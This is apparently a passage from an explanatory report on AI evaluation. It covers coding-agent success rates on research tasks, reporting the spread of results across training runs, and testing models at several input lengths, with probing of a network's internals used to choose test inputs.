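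OpenAI's *Research acceleration* breaks down the success of its coding agents on research tasks in a similar way. In October 2026, estimated success was 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied more by kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. METR found an even sharper division for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model's average success was near 50 percent, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third.

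Researchers making a claim about a training method should run it several times and report the spread of results as well as the best one. The criterion that Ebrahimi and colleagues used, one success in 15 runs, is suitable for testing whether a network can learn a task but gives little evidence of how a typical run performs. A claim about one finished model should be tested on that model. Few developers could afford to train a frontier model several times just to compare the results, but developers can repeat the tests on long inputs for each new version instead of assuming that an equal score means equal behaviour.

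Tests should include some inputs longer than the usual ones, at several lengths up to the claimed bound. Testing only at the longest length can miss failures in between. For example, the drifting dial's error reaches a full circle after 720 ones, so its answers are right again. A random sequence of 1,440 symbols contains about 720 ones, so the dial would pass a test at that length despite failing at length 700.

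Evidence about a network's internals can help testers decide which inputs to try. If probing and patching suggest that the network counts 1s, sequences with very many or very few 1s are an obvious choice. If it seems to combine symbols in pairs, sequences longer than its layers can combine are more informative. A complete account of a large model's computation is rarely available, but even a partial one can point to a weakness that would take millions of random tests to find.
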